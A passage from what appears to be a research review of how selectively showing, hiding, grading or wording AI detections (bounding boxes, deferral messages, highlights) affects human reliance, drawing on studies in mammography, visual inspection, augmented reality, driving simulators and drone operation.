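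V(x) assumes that people see a number that is correct given everything the designer has held back. This assumption would be harder to meet in a display that hides bounding boxes. A driver sees no number for an unmarked stretch of road, and cannot work one out without knowing the selection rule. Working one out is even harder if the designer picks boxes for their effect on reliance, because the boxes shown are then no longer a fair sample of what the detector found.

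### Whether the two results conflict

The camera-trap and fact-checking experiments seem to support opposite policies for uncertain cases. Bondi and colleagues found that people did better without the AI's answer, while under Agarwal and colleagues' best policy, people see it.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each display showed. Participants in the camera-trap experiment read that the AI "predicts no animal present" about photographs on which it did no better than chance, where a calibrated display would have shown 50%. Because the AI had been right on nine out of ten practice photographs, a person could reasonably have taken the prediction to be about 90% certain. The fact-checkers didn't have this problem because their display showed when an assessment was uncertain. Some of the camera-trap results support this explanation. On photographs that the AI got wrong, people who saw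 both the prediction and the deferral message scored about 50%, so the message seems to have prevented most of the harm.

The tasks differed too. Fact-checkers reported using outside sources for 64% of statements and tended to trust their own findings too much. The people judging photographs had only the picture, were often close to guessing, and followed the AI more when they were less confident.

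The results are therefore compatible, because an unqualified answer can mislead people in uncertain cases, while a calibrated one neither harms nor helps them much. No experiment has yet tested this directly by showing the same people the same hard cases both with a prediction alone and with a calibrated percentage.

The fact-checking data cast some doubt on the idea that a deferral message makes people concentrate harder. Compared with people who saw no individual assessment, those who saw one between 25% and 75% spent about the same time on a statement and were slightly less likely to use outside sources. Confident assessments cut the time by four to seven seconds. People seem to have put in less effort when the assessment was confident, rather than more when it was uncertain. However, a percentage may not prompt the same effort as the message "AI model deferred".

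### From whole cases to scenes with many objects

In both experiments, each case had one question and one answer. A deferral told the person exactly where to look, and nothing else on the screen competed for attention. At the junction with thirty boxes, hiding one changes how much attention the others get. V(x) can't represent this effect because it describes one probability at a time. Agarwal and colleagues show how to extend it to more than two possible answers, but thirty detections that may each be real or false have more than a billion possible combinations.

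The closest evidence comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination or none. An AI scored each condition separately, so the display could withhold one score and show the other two. Clinicians treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. For half of the clinicians, the words "the model defers to you" replaced scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the selection was far better than a real system could achieve.

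| For the conditions with misleading scores | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading scores eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians therefore did not decide as they had without AI, even though each had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether a condition was present or absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read it as "condition absent", or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test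 that difference. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

A similar effect could well be stronger with bounding boxes. The clinicians saw a line on the screen for every condition, including the deferred ones, and had to give an answer for each. A driver or radiologist gets no such prompt for an object whose box is hidden.

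## Experiments with missing, false and graded highlights

Some researchers have studied how people cope with detection errors by removing boxes, adding false ones or putting boxes in the wrong place. Others have kept every mark on the screen and varied how strongly each one stands out.

### Counting with missing and false boxes

In the counting study, de Witte and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 36 people in each. Participants counted the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs, and only the marks on the photographs differed between experiments. The researchers shifted boxes until the area shared with the correct box was half of the total area the two covered, removed half of the boxes, added an equal number of false ones, or replaced each box with a small red dot at its centre.

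| Marks on the photographs | Average counting error | Seconds per photograph | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Half the boxes false | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Correct dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 63.7 |

Unlike missing and false boxes, shifted boxes did not significantly reduce accuracy or trust, but they added almost 13 seconds per photograph, probably because people counted more carefully. Even with missing or false boxes, people did better than with no boxes.

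Trust changed much more than performance. The paper gives no effect sizes, but its averages and standard deviations imply that missing boxes raised the counting error by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust by about 2.9 standard deviations. False boxes raised the error by about 0.4 standard deviations and lowered trust by about 2.3. People who were helped by half a set of boxes still rated the system 24 out of 100, presumably because they could see the unmarked fish.

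Hiding the boxes around objects in plain view might therefore reduce operators' trust, unless they know that the display leaves things out on purpose. The loss would probably be smaller in driving, because a driver doesn't need a box around every parked car, whereas a person counting fish needs every fish marked.

### Cancers without a mark

Missing boxes are harder to notice when the objects are hard to see. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. They asked 20 trained film readers to decide which of 60 women to call back for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose many cases that the software had got wrong. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong part of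 the image for 11, and marked nothing for nine.

The readers found 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers expected. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without the software's marks, and these readers found 68%. Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. The researchers concluded from these readers' comments that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on film, and the table leaves those six out.

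| Cancers | Found by readers with the marks | Found by readers without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | about 88% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (9) | 55% | 67% |
| Not marked (5) | 33% | 54% |
| All 24 | 61% | 73% |

The 88% is calculated from the other figures. The overall difference of 12 points is about one standard deviation between readers, judging by the reported test statistic. The difference was largest for unmarked cancers, as one would expect if readers took the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

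But the readers without the software also did slightly better on cancers that it had marked correctly, though the difference was not statistically significant. A correct mark should not make a cancer harder to find, so this difference may reflect the readers rather than the marks. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The unaided readers also called back slightly more healthy women (14% against 10%), so they may have been more inclined to call women back in general. If the groups already differed by 7 points, the missing marks would account for about 14 of the 21 points, an estimate based on only five cancers.

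Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may stop searching too soon, or may notice something odd, see that the software has not marked it, and decide it is harmless. In the second case, readers are using the software to make the diagnosis, although its makers intended it only to help them notice things.

An earlier trial with the same software gives some support to the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman's scan tended to judge it more accurately when they saw it with the software. Relying on the software in this way is reasonable when unmarked scans are mostly healthy. In that trial, each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, so the chance that an unmarked case was a cancer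 had risen from very roughly one in seven to one in three. The researchers did not tell the readers about this change, and the readers had all learned from the earlier trial to expect the software to miss fewer cancers.

Some of the experts did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five thought its marks had become more useful, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Experts can therefore see a display with fewer marks as an improvement even when it omits more of what they are looking for.

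Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, used eye tracking to study how people search with such marks. 47 untrained participants looked for targets in visual noise, and some participants used simulated software that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall but missed more of the unmarked targets than people who searched without marks. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify objects rather than find them, and had no clear benefit or harm. In both experiments, people with marks looked at a smaller part of the image.

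### Faults on a chocolate line

People inspecting simulated factory products seem to have relied less on the absence of a mark. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* reports two experiments with 30 people each. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a picture was damaged. Before each picture, they saw a message saying whether a simulated AI had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The table gives error rates from the second experiment, which used only the hardest kind of fault.

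| What the AI got right or wrong | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault, so no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in good chocolate | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Across all the pictures, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, and cut the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. They did harm only when they marked the wrong bar. People then spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the picture, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and looked at the real fault in 54% of the pictures instead of 75%. They seem to have checked the marked bar, seen that it was intact and often concluded that the whole batch was fine, so their overreliance on the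 box led them to reject a correct message.

The researchers found little other sign of over-reliance. A display that could show boxes did not make people overlook significantly more of the faults that the AI missed. People looked at those faults about as often with the display as without it (68.4% and 68.9% of pictures). The mammogram readers, by contrast, seem to have missed many more cancers when the software gave no prompt.

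Part of the explanation is that the two studies made different comparisons. Alberdi and colleagues compared readers who had the software with readers who had no help. The chocolate inspectors always had the AI's verdict, and when it missed a fault they read that the chocolate was okay, whether or not the display could show boxes. If that message misled them, it would have raised the error rate in both columns of the table. The message may well have misled them, because without boxes they missed 43.1% of the faults when it was "okay" and about 30% when it was "faulty".

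The images also differed. Mammograms contain many harmless irregularities, so a reader who notices something odd can still dismiss it because the AI didn't mark it, whereas any crack in the chocolate pictures was a fault. The researchers add that people who found a fault the AI had missed usually did so before they would have had reason to stop looking. The AI was also wrong in 30% of the cases where it reported good chocolate, which may have discouraged people from relying on it. With 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

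Every faulty picture in these experiments contained a single fault. The researchers also describe a related study in which the AI highlighted some faults in a picture and missed others. Most people kept searching after they saw a highlighted fault, but a few stopped. That study more closely resembles the situation at a junction where the display shows six boxes out of thirty.

### Withholding part of the AI's output

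A direct test of selective presentation has to keep the AI's output the same and change how much of it people see. The counting study instead imitated better and worse detectors, and it did not use confidence or importance to choose which boxes to remove. The mammogram and chocolate studies only compared people who saw all of the marks with people who saw none.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, came closer by withholding only one kind of output. They ran four experiments with 36 to 39 participants each, 152 in total, none of whom had medical training. Each participant searched 300 mammograms for cancers, which the researchers had edited into 30 of them. A simulated AI flagged 20 of these 30 and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Its output was a message instead of a box, and it appeared beside the image.

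| | Message on flagged images | Message on all other images |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | "Cancer Present" | none |
| Experiment 2 | "Cancer Likely" | none |
| Experiment 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| Experiment 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

In principle, the extra messages in the last two experiments add no information. Someone who knows that the AI comments only on suspicious images can infer "absent" when an image has no message. With or without the extra messages, 10 of the 190 unflagged images contained a cancer.

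Participants nevertheless missed more cancers when every image had a message. This difference accounted for about 5% of the variation in misses that the other factors left unexplained. The extra messages also widened the gap between misses on unflagged and flagged cancers, Patterson and Kunar's measure of over-reliance. That effect was larger, at 19%. False alarms hardly differed. Participants missed the fewest cancers in Experiment 1, where a definite message appeared only on flagged images.

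This matters for the "no threat" cues that Wiczorek and colleagues tested because it suggests that people rely more on an explicit all-clear than on the lack of a warning. If so, an unmarked stretch of road may mislead a driver less than a green all-clear light would. It also shows that withholding part of an AI's output can sometimes help people.

However, the comparison is between separate experiments, and in Experiment 2 people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, the opposite of what over-reliance would produce. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, which will have made the displays without an all-clear look better on their measure of over-reliance. The study also had no condition without AI, so it cannot show whether people would have found more of the unflagged cancers unaided.

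Warning people about the AI's mistakes is another possible remedy. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), people searched mammograms with marks that were sometimes wrong. A mild warning about the marks' drawbacks did little. When the researchers explicitly told people not to use the marks, they made fewer misses and false alarms on images with incorrect marks. When cancers were rarer, the same instruction reduced false alarms but not misses. People still made more errors with incorrect marks in every experiment, so the instruction did not eliminate their effect.

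### Soft highlighting

Designers can reduce the influence of boxes without hiding any by varying their emphasis, as Kneusel and Mozer (2017) propose in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*. An ordinary display uses what they call hard highlighting, drawing the same box round every area that scores above a threshold. Soft highlighting makes an area stand out more as the AI's confidence increases. For example, a half-hidden child with a score of 0.4 would get no box on a hard display with a threshold of 0.5, but a soft display would give the child some emphasis, and a car with a score of 0.99 more.

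Kneusel and Mozer tested the idea with synthetic and natural images, and people performed better with soft highlighting than with hard boxes. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) report a similar result in *Analog Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) information can be more effective than binary marks*. Untrained observers viewing artificial images generally did better when the strength of a mark varied with the strength of the computer's evidence than when marks were either present or absent. The advantage was similar for common and rare targets.

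Signal detection theory helps explain these results. A threshold reduces each score to a yes or a no, so the operator cannot tell a score just above the threshold from one near the maximum. The size of this effect can be calculated for an ideal case in which half of the places an operator checks contain a target, the operator and the detector each have a d′ of 1.5, and their mistakes are unrelated.

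| What an ideal operator has to go on | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Their own view of the image | 77% |
| Their own view and a box for scores above the midpoint | 84% |
| Their own view and the exact score | 86% |

Most of the benefit comes from having the detector, and grading its marks adds about two points. Grading would add more if the designer had chosen a poor threshold. Real operators may gain more or less than this, because they combine evidence imperfectly and a faint mark may change where they look.

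Some evidence suggests that strong marks draw attention away from everything outside them. The chocolate study cites an experiment on tumours in medical images, in which people were better at finding tumours inside a complete circle than inside a dashed circle or between two bars, but worse at finding tumours outside the complete circle. A bounding box is also a complete outline, so it may have the same drawback.

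Smaller marks can also reduce clutter. In the counting study, dots roughly halved the average error compared with correct boxes, although both marked every creature. De Witte and colleagues suggest that overlapping boxes form new rectangles that people mistake for extra or empty boxes. A designer might therefore try smaller marks before hiding any. But a dot does not show how far an object extends, which an operator may need to know in other tasks.

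Like a display threshold, soft highlighting has the weakness of giving the most emphasis to the objects that are easiest for the detector to identify. If people find the same objects easy, the strongest marks appear where people need them least. People might also learn to take a faint mark as a sign that they can look elsewhere.

Wording can also weaken a mark without grading it. When Patterson and Kunar replaced "present" with "likely", the gap between unflagged and flagged cancers shrank, but people also became slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. "Likely" appeared on every flagged image, so it made all the alerts sound less certain, and people could not use it to decide which ones to doubt.

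### Showing doubt about a box's boundary

Soft highlighting draws attention to high-confidence detections, but a person checking the detector's work may need to focus on the uncertain ones. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a display that emphasises uncertainty on people who corrected boxes in photographs of traffic.

A detector can classify an object as a car with high confidence and still draw the box badly, because the confidence score for the class doesn't measure how well the box is placed. The researchers' detector therefore also estimated its uncertainty about the position of each edge of a box. Their display averaged the four estimates and coloured the border from blue for low uncertainty to red for high uncertainty.

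The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to ordinary boxes and 60 to coloured ones. Everyone corrected the boxes on 15 photographs. The researchers scored each corrected box by its overlap with a reference box they had drawn themselves.

| | Average overlap with the reference boxes | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's boxes before correction | 86.9% | – |
| After correction, ordinary boxes | 88.3% | 26.7 |
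| After correction, coloured boxes | 89.0% | 24.8 |

The colours improved overlap by 0.4 standard deviations and speed by 0.3. Neither result is very secure across all the photographs, partly because the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. The gain in speed was not significant in a stricter analysis. When the researchers adjusted for the boxes' initial accuracy, the gain in overlap was clear only on photographs of medium or high difficulty. People reported about the same mental effort with both displays.

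Records of 10,574 boxes show that when boxes were not coloured, people were more likely to adjust those with high detector confidence, which usually needed little correction, than those with low confidence. With coloured boxes, they did the reverse. This saved time, but Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that people may come to treat a blue border as a guarantee and stop checking those boxes. They suggest asking people to review some blue boxes regularly and tracking how often people correct them.

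The researchers fixed every object's class label, so the experiment did not test displays of doubt about the class. That doubt is usually more important to someone deciding whether to rely on a car, because confusing a pedestrian with a pylon matters much more than placing a box's left edge a few pixels out. The fish counters were no less accurate when every box was badly placed. Doubt about the boundary could still help a driver indirectly, since it tends to be higher for partly hidden objects.

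The study also does not show whether the colours distract people from objects that have no box, because the researchers scored only objects that were already boxed. Unmarked objects can be common in such data. When the researchers checked the original labels of their 97 photographs, they had to add 430 objects to the 566 already labelled. Nearly all the added objects were cars that were small, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

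Both groups saw the same boxes, so this experiment tested emphasis, not selection. Its result contrasts with the pilot sessions of Xu and colleagues, where "certain" and "uncertain" labels confused annotators. A colour scale may be easier to read at a glance than a word on each box. The tasks also differed, because Xu's annotators also had to decide whether each marked face was real.

### Cues in augmented reality

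Emphasis can also be too effective. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 students search a room for one of 48 similar objects built from coloured blocks. Each student first studied a picture of the target for five seconds. An augmented-reality headset, which projects graphics into the wearer's view of the room, then provided one of three cues or none:

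- An arrow pointed to the target's position in the room.
- A small map showed the room from above, with the target highlighted.
- An icon kept the picture of the target in view, without showing where it was.

The cues were always right for 28 of the students. For the other 28, they were wrong in two of every 12 trials. In those trials the target was missing from the room, the arrow or map led to an object that looked very similar, and the correct response was to report the target absent. The researchers had told this group that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

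Warden and colleagues explain the value of a cue with a simple model of search. If a person looks at objects one by one, and finds the target halfway through on average, then

search time = a + nT/2

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. They estimate T at about 0.4 seconds. Inspecting half of the 48 objects would then take nearly 10 seconds, while a person who follows an arrow has to inspect only one. At the same speed, a driver would need 12 seconds to inspect all thirty boxes at the junction and 2.4 seconds to inspect six. Cars and pedestrians are easier to recognise than nearly identical blocks, so the real times would be shorter, but the ratio would be similar.

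The arrow saved about 10 seconds, an improvement of 1.45 standard deviations over searching without a cue. The map also saved time (0.87 standard deviations), but people were slower with the icon than with no cue (0.44), perhaps because they carefully compared each object with the icon. All three cues made people more accurate.

The advantage reversed when the cue was wrong.

| | Right answers when the cue was right | Right answers when the cue was wrong |
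|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

The difference between the arrow and the icon in the wrong-cue trials was very large, at 2.6 standard deviations. (One sentence of the paper gives 57% for the icon, but 43% fits the error rate reported elsewhere in the paper.) People did about as badly with the map as with the arrow. With either one, they had to compare the object in front of them with a fading memory of the target, while the icon let them check directly. People who overruled a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who followed it took 11 seconds.

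Wrong arrows hurt accuracy, but they were rare enough that the arrow was still the best cue overall. At the study's error rate, the figures in the table imply about 76% right answers with the arrow, 74% with the icon and 65% without a cue. If people behaved the same way however reliable the cues were, the icon would lead to more right answers than the arrow once cues were right less than 77% of the time, and so would searching without a cue below 68%. In practice, people would probably follow the arrow less as it became less reliable.

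This study varied the type of cue and how often it was wrong, but it never showed only some of several detections. The target was absent whenever the cue was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often a compelling cue makes people overlook a real target elsewhere, a gap that matters for hidden boxes. The researchers cite earlier work in which cues in a head-mounted display made soldiers less likely to notice more important threats that had no cue.

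## Driving and drone studies

Most of the experiments described so far used still images. On the road, the scene changes while a person looks at it, and an automated car acts whether or not the person responds. In many driving studies, participants are passengers who cannot take over, so the studies can measure how comfortable people feel but not whether they rely on the car at the right times.

### Vague explanations and concealed errors

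In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested whether passengers feel safer when an automated car's explanations are less specific. The 39 participants sat in a driving simulator and wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. Each took three automated rides of about four minutes, in varying order. A voice announced what the car had detected and why it was stopping, moving off or changing lanes. Passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

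On one ride, the voice used vague terms, calling pedestrians "road users", traffic lights "traffic signs" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". The researchers edited these explanations so that no detection errors showed. The other two rides used specific terms. On one, the voice gave 22 explanations and made one error, when it called a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 explanations were wrong, including one that said a green traffic light was switched off. None of the errors affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

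| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Passengers were significantly less anxious with vague explanations than with specific ones that were wrong half the time. They also pressed the button less and had less desire to take over, but they did not feel significantly safer. Vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer or less anxious than specific ones that were nearly always right.

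Vague output probably kept passengers comfortable by concealing errors, but only compared with a system that revealed many errors. One passenger explained that general words made the car seem to understand its surroundings better because the words were correct. The danger is that passengers would then feel as safe with a bad detector as with a good one. The study did not test this directly, which would require comparing two rides with vague output, one concealing few errors and the other concealing many.

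Vague words don't hide every error. "Vehicle" can hide a car being mistaken for a van because it covers both. But under the researchers' rules, a pedestrian was a "road user" and a bicycle was a "vehicle", so a passenger could have noticed the car mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist if the researchers had not edited the explanations.

It is unclear whether the extra anxiety was appropriate. The car drove well on every ride, so the errors were harmless, but passengers had no way of knowing that. On a real road, a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists might misjudge how they will move.

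Eye-tracking data suggest that exposed errors may have kept people watching the road. Omeiza and colleagues compared each passenger's gaze with that of a researcher who watched the lane ahead and the road users that the voice mentioned. Passengers' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the ride with many errors (an average distance of 3.2, compared with 4.4 on the ride with vague explanations and 7.7 on the ride with one error). The paper's discussion lists the distance for the ride with many errors as the largest, but its results show it was the smallest. One passenger on that ride wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decisions. However, each kind of explanation was used on a different route, so the scenery could also account for the difference.

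### Drivers who have seen the system fail

If errors keep people alert, a system that seems faultless may leave them unprepared. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested this with 48 people driving in a simulated suburb. They had to monitor their car's automatic emergency braking for failures. Depending on the group, the system missed some hazards, worked perfectly or braked for hazards that weren't there. Drivers with less sensitive systems were more vigilant and did better when a potentially fatal failure occurred. Drivers did significantly worse when the car was more automated, whichever kind of error its braking system tended to make.

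An earlier simulator experiment compared the same three kinds of system. After nine encounters with their system, drivers who had learned to expect misses avoided an undetected pedestrian better than drivers who were used to false alarms or perfect performance.

False alarms did not make drivers more vigilant. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, students with a false-alarm-prone aid apparently kept watching the gauge even when the aid was silent. One possible reason for the difference is that the aid only gave warnings, so each false alarm gave the students something to check. A car that brakes needlessly has already acted, and the driver may conclude that it is too cautious to miss anything.

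A higher display threshold may not make drivers more vigilant, even though it also produces more misses and fewer false alarms. Drivers in the simulator learned from misses because they experienced them, when the car failed to brake. If a display hides a doubtful detection and the car still responds to the object, the driver may notice nothing wrong. Someone who sees only confident, correct boxes has much the same experience as a driver with a perfect system, although the detector is no better than before.

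Suppose a car fails at one junction in 200, but its detector produces a visibly doubtful box at one in ten. After 50 junctions, a driver has a 78% chance of never having seen the car fail. If the display shows every box, the driver also has a 99.5% chance of having seen a doubtful one. Doubtful boxes can therefore teach drivers about the detector's limits before the first failure, and a display that hides them removes this source of experience. No experiment seems to have tested whether hiding them makes drivers less vigilant.

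### Selecting by importance to the driving task

A designer could instead keep only the boxes around objects that matter most for the next driving decision, whether or not they reassure the driver. In *DRUformer*, Niu, Ding and colleagues (2023) present a detector that tries to identify these objects. They train it on objects that people have labelled as important rather than on where drivers look, because drivers also look at things like interesting billboards.

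An object's importance depends on its relation to other things in the scene. In one of the paper's examples, two pedestrians are close together, but only one is walking in the car's lane. A program that assesses each pedestrian separately could easily rate them the same, because they differ in their position relative to the lane markings. Importance also depends on where the car is going. A pedestrian on the road to the left matters most if the driver is about to turn left, but if the driver is not turning, one straight ahead matters most.

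DRUformer first describes each object it finds as a list of numbers. It adds an entry for the car itself, combined with a command such as "turn left". It then compares every entry with every other using

weights = softmax(q · k / √D)

Here q and k are lists of D numbers that the program derives from the two entries it is comparing. A larger product q · k gives the second entry more influence on the first, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The program uses these weights to mix information from the whole scene into its description of each object. After three rounds of this, it predicts which objects are important, without anyone having to specify in advance that a relation such as a pedestrian's to a traffic light matters.

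Niu and colleagues trained and tested the system on 17,785 driving scenes from the Tokyo region. They counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was more than half of the total area the two covered.

| System | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Full DRUformer | 80.7% |
| Without the driver's intended direction | 77.1% |
| Without relations between objects | 68.2% |
| DETR, a general object detector | 67.1% |

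Relations account for most of the improvement. The 3.6-point gain from using the driver's intention is less certain, because small design changes can have effects of about that size. For example, adding a fourth round of comparisons lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Still, using the driver's intention addresses the weakness of *Where and What*, which selected objects straight ahead when the driver wanted to turn left.

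Fukuchi and Yamada's bounding-box method selects detections by predicted reliance, which can produce a different display from selecting them by importance. The table gives invented examples for a driver turning left at the junction.

| Detection | Importance to the turn | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing the road on the left | High | Increases it if the box is correct |
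| Parked car on the right | Low | Increases it slightly |
| Pylon in the car's path labelled "pedestrian" | High if the car will brake for it | Reduces it |

A rule that preserves high reliance might show the parked car and hide the mislabelled pylon. A rule based on importance would leave out the parked car, but whether it showed the pylon would depend on how importance was defined. People labelling the scene might consider the pylon unimportant. Niu and colleagues describe another test, in which researchers remove an object from the scene and see whether the predicted driving action changes. The pylon is important by that test, because without it the predicted action would no longer be to brake.

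Pointing out the most important pedestrian may not help a driver who has already seen them. Niu and colleagues measured how well the system matches people's labels, but they did not test it on drivers, so their results do not show how it affects reliance. The system also cannot alert a driver to an important object it fails to detect.

### When people want an explanation

Designers could also decide what to show based on what people want. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) had 18 people watch 38 short driving videos and imagine they were passengers in an automated car. After each video, the participants rated how necessary an explanation was from 1 to 10.

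The average rating per clip ranged from 2.3 to 8.2, but people often disagreed about the same clip. The standard deviation between people averaged 3.0 points. They agreed most about a sudden stop and least about a car gradually speeding up. People the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did.

The need for an explanation correlated most with near-crashes, though weakly (0.18). It hardly correlated with the presence of pedestrians (0.02) or a stop sign (0.01). Shen and colleagues conclude that people want explanations when something unexpected happens. If so, a display that always boxes pedestrians and never boxes parked cars would often show the wrong things. A parked car that suddenly pulls out probably needs a box more than a pedestrian waiting at a crossing does.

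The researchers also built a larger collection of 1,103 clips. Five student annotators marked the moment in each clip when a passenger would need an explanation and scored how necessary it was. A program trained on these scores was only moderately good at recognising such moments. Given one moment that called for an explanation and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 63% to 68% of the time, depending on how strong the need had to be for a moment to count.

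These ratings measure what people want, which may differ from what would help them. A driver who trusts the car too much may see no need for an explanation at a junction where the car is about to fail. People agree most that they want an explanation in a near-crash, but that is also when they have the least time to use it.

### Asking a person about doubtful pedestrians

*Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that asks the operator about doubtful detections instead of hiding them as a display threshold would. When the car cannot predict whether a pedestrian will cross, it treats them as crossing and prepares to slow down. The operator can correct this if the pedestrian is clearly not going to cross, for instance because they are looking at a phone.

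With this arrangement, the operator only has to deal with possible false alarms, much as the face annotators did with the zealous AI. An operator who does nothing causes an unnecessary stop at worst. But the operator can still make a dangerous mistake by deciding that a pedestrian who is about to step into the road will stay put.

Eighteen people tested the idea in a driving simulator, using four methods of responding. They played Tetris on a phone until an alarm sounded, and then had six seconds to respond before the car began to brake. Two of the methods let them keep the car moving by pressing the accelerator. The other two let them change the car's prediction, using either a button on the steering wheel or a touchscreen. The detection display drew a red box around the doubtful pedestrian and blue boxes around other objects.

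| How people responded | Detection display | Correct outcomes | Times the car failed to stop for a crossing pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | No | 89% | 4 |
| Accelerator | Yes | 87% | 6 |
| Button | Yes | 79% | 8 |
| Touchscreen | Yes | 91% | 4 |

Each method had 53 or 54 encounters with a crossing pedestrian. The researchers intended a real car to have emergency braking as a backup but left it out of the experiment.

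Adding the display did not help people who used the accelerator, and it had no significant effect on their workload. Kuribayashi and colleagues think the display divided people's attention, because they looked at it before acting. The difference in accuracy, about two encounters in a hundred, is too small to show this. The comparison between the button and the touchscreen is better evidence. Both methods used the same display, but people with the touchscreen responded by touching the box itself, so they did not have to split their attention between the information and the control.

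Overall workload was significantly lower with the touchscreen than with either accelerator method. People slightly preferred the button even though they were least accurate with it, so their preferences would have been a poor guide to which design was safest.

Some participants complained that the box made it harder to see the pedestrian they had to judge. A small marker beside the pedestrian might have worked better, since participants needed to see the pedestrian's posture and gaze.

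The experiment presented at most one doubtful pedestrian at a time. If there were five at a junction, the operator would have little more than a second for each, and the system would have to choose which ones to refer to the operator. Kuribayashi and colleagues leave how it should choose to future work.

### Modelling a drone operator's reliance

An operator's response to a display also depends on what they have learned from earlier ones. Christian Lebiere and colleagues simulate this learning in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, using the ACT-R model mentioned earlier. Their simulated operator pans across an overhead image in a drone interface to find a target. Before each search, the operator chooses to get help from either an automated aid or a human commander. The aid immediately shows an arrow that points the right way 70% of the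 time. The commander's arrow is always right but takes five seconds to appear.

The interface can show how old the aid's data are and how many sensors detected the target. The aid fails if the data are more than 24 hours old or come from only one sensor. Operators can therefore predict every failure if they see both facts, but only some failures if they see just one.

The model stores each search as a memory of what the display showed, which aid the operator chose and what happened. The strength of a memory is

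activation = log(Σ t^(−0.5)) + random noise

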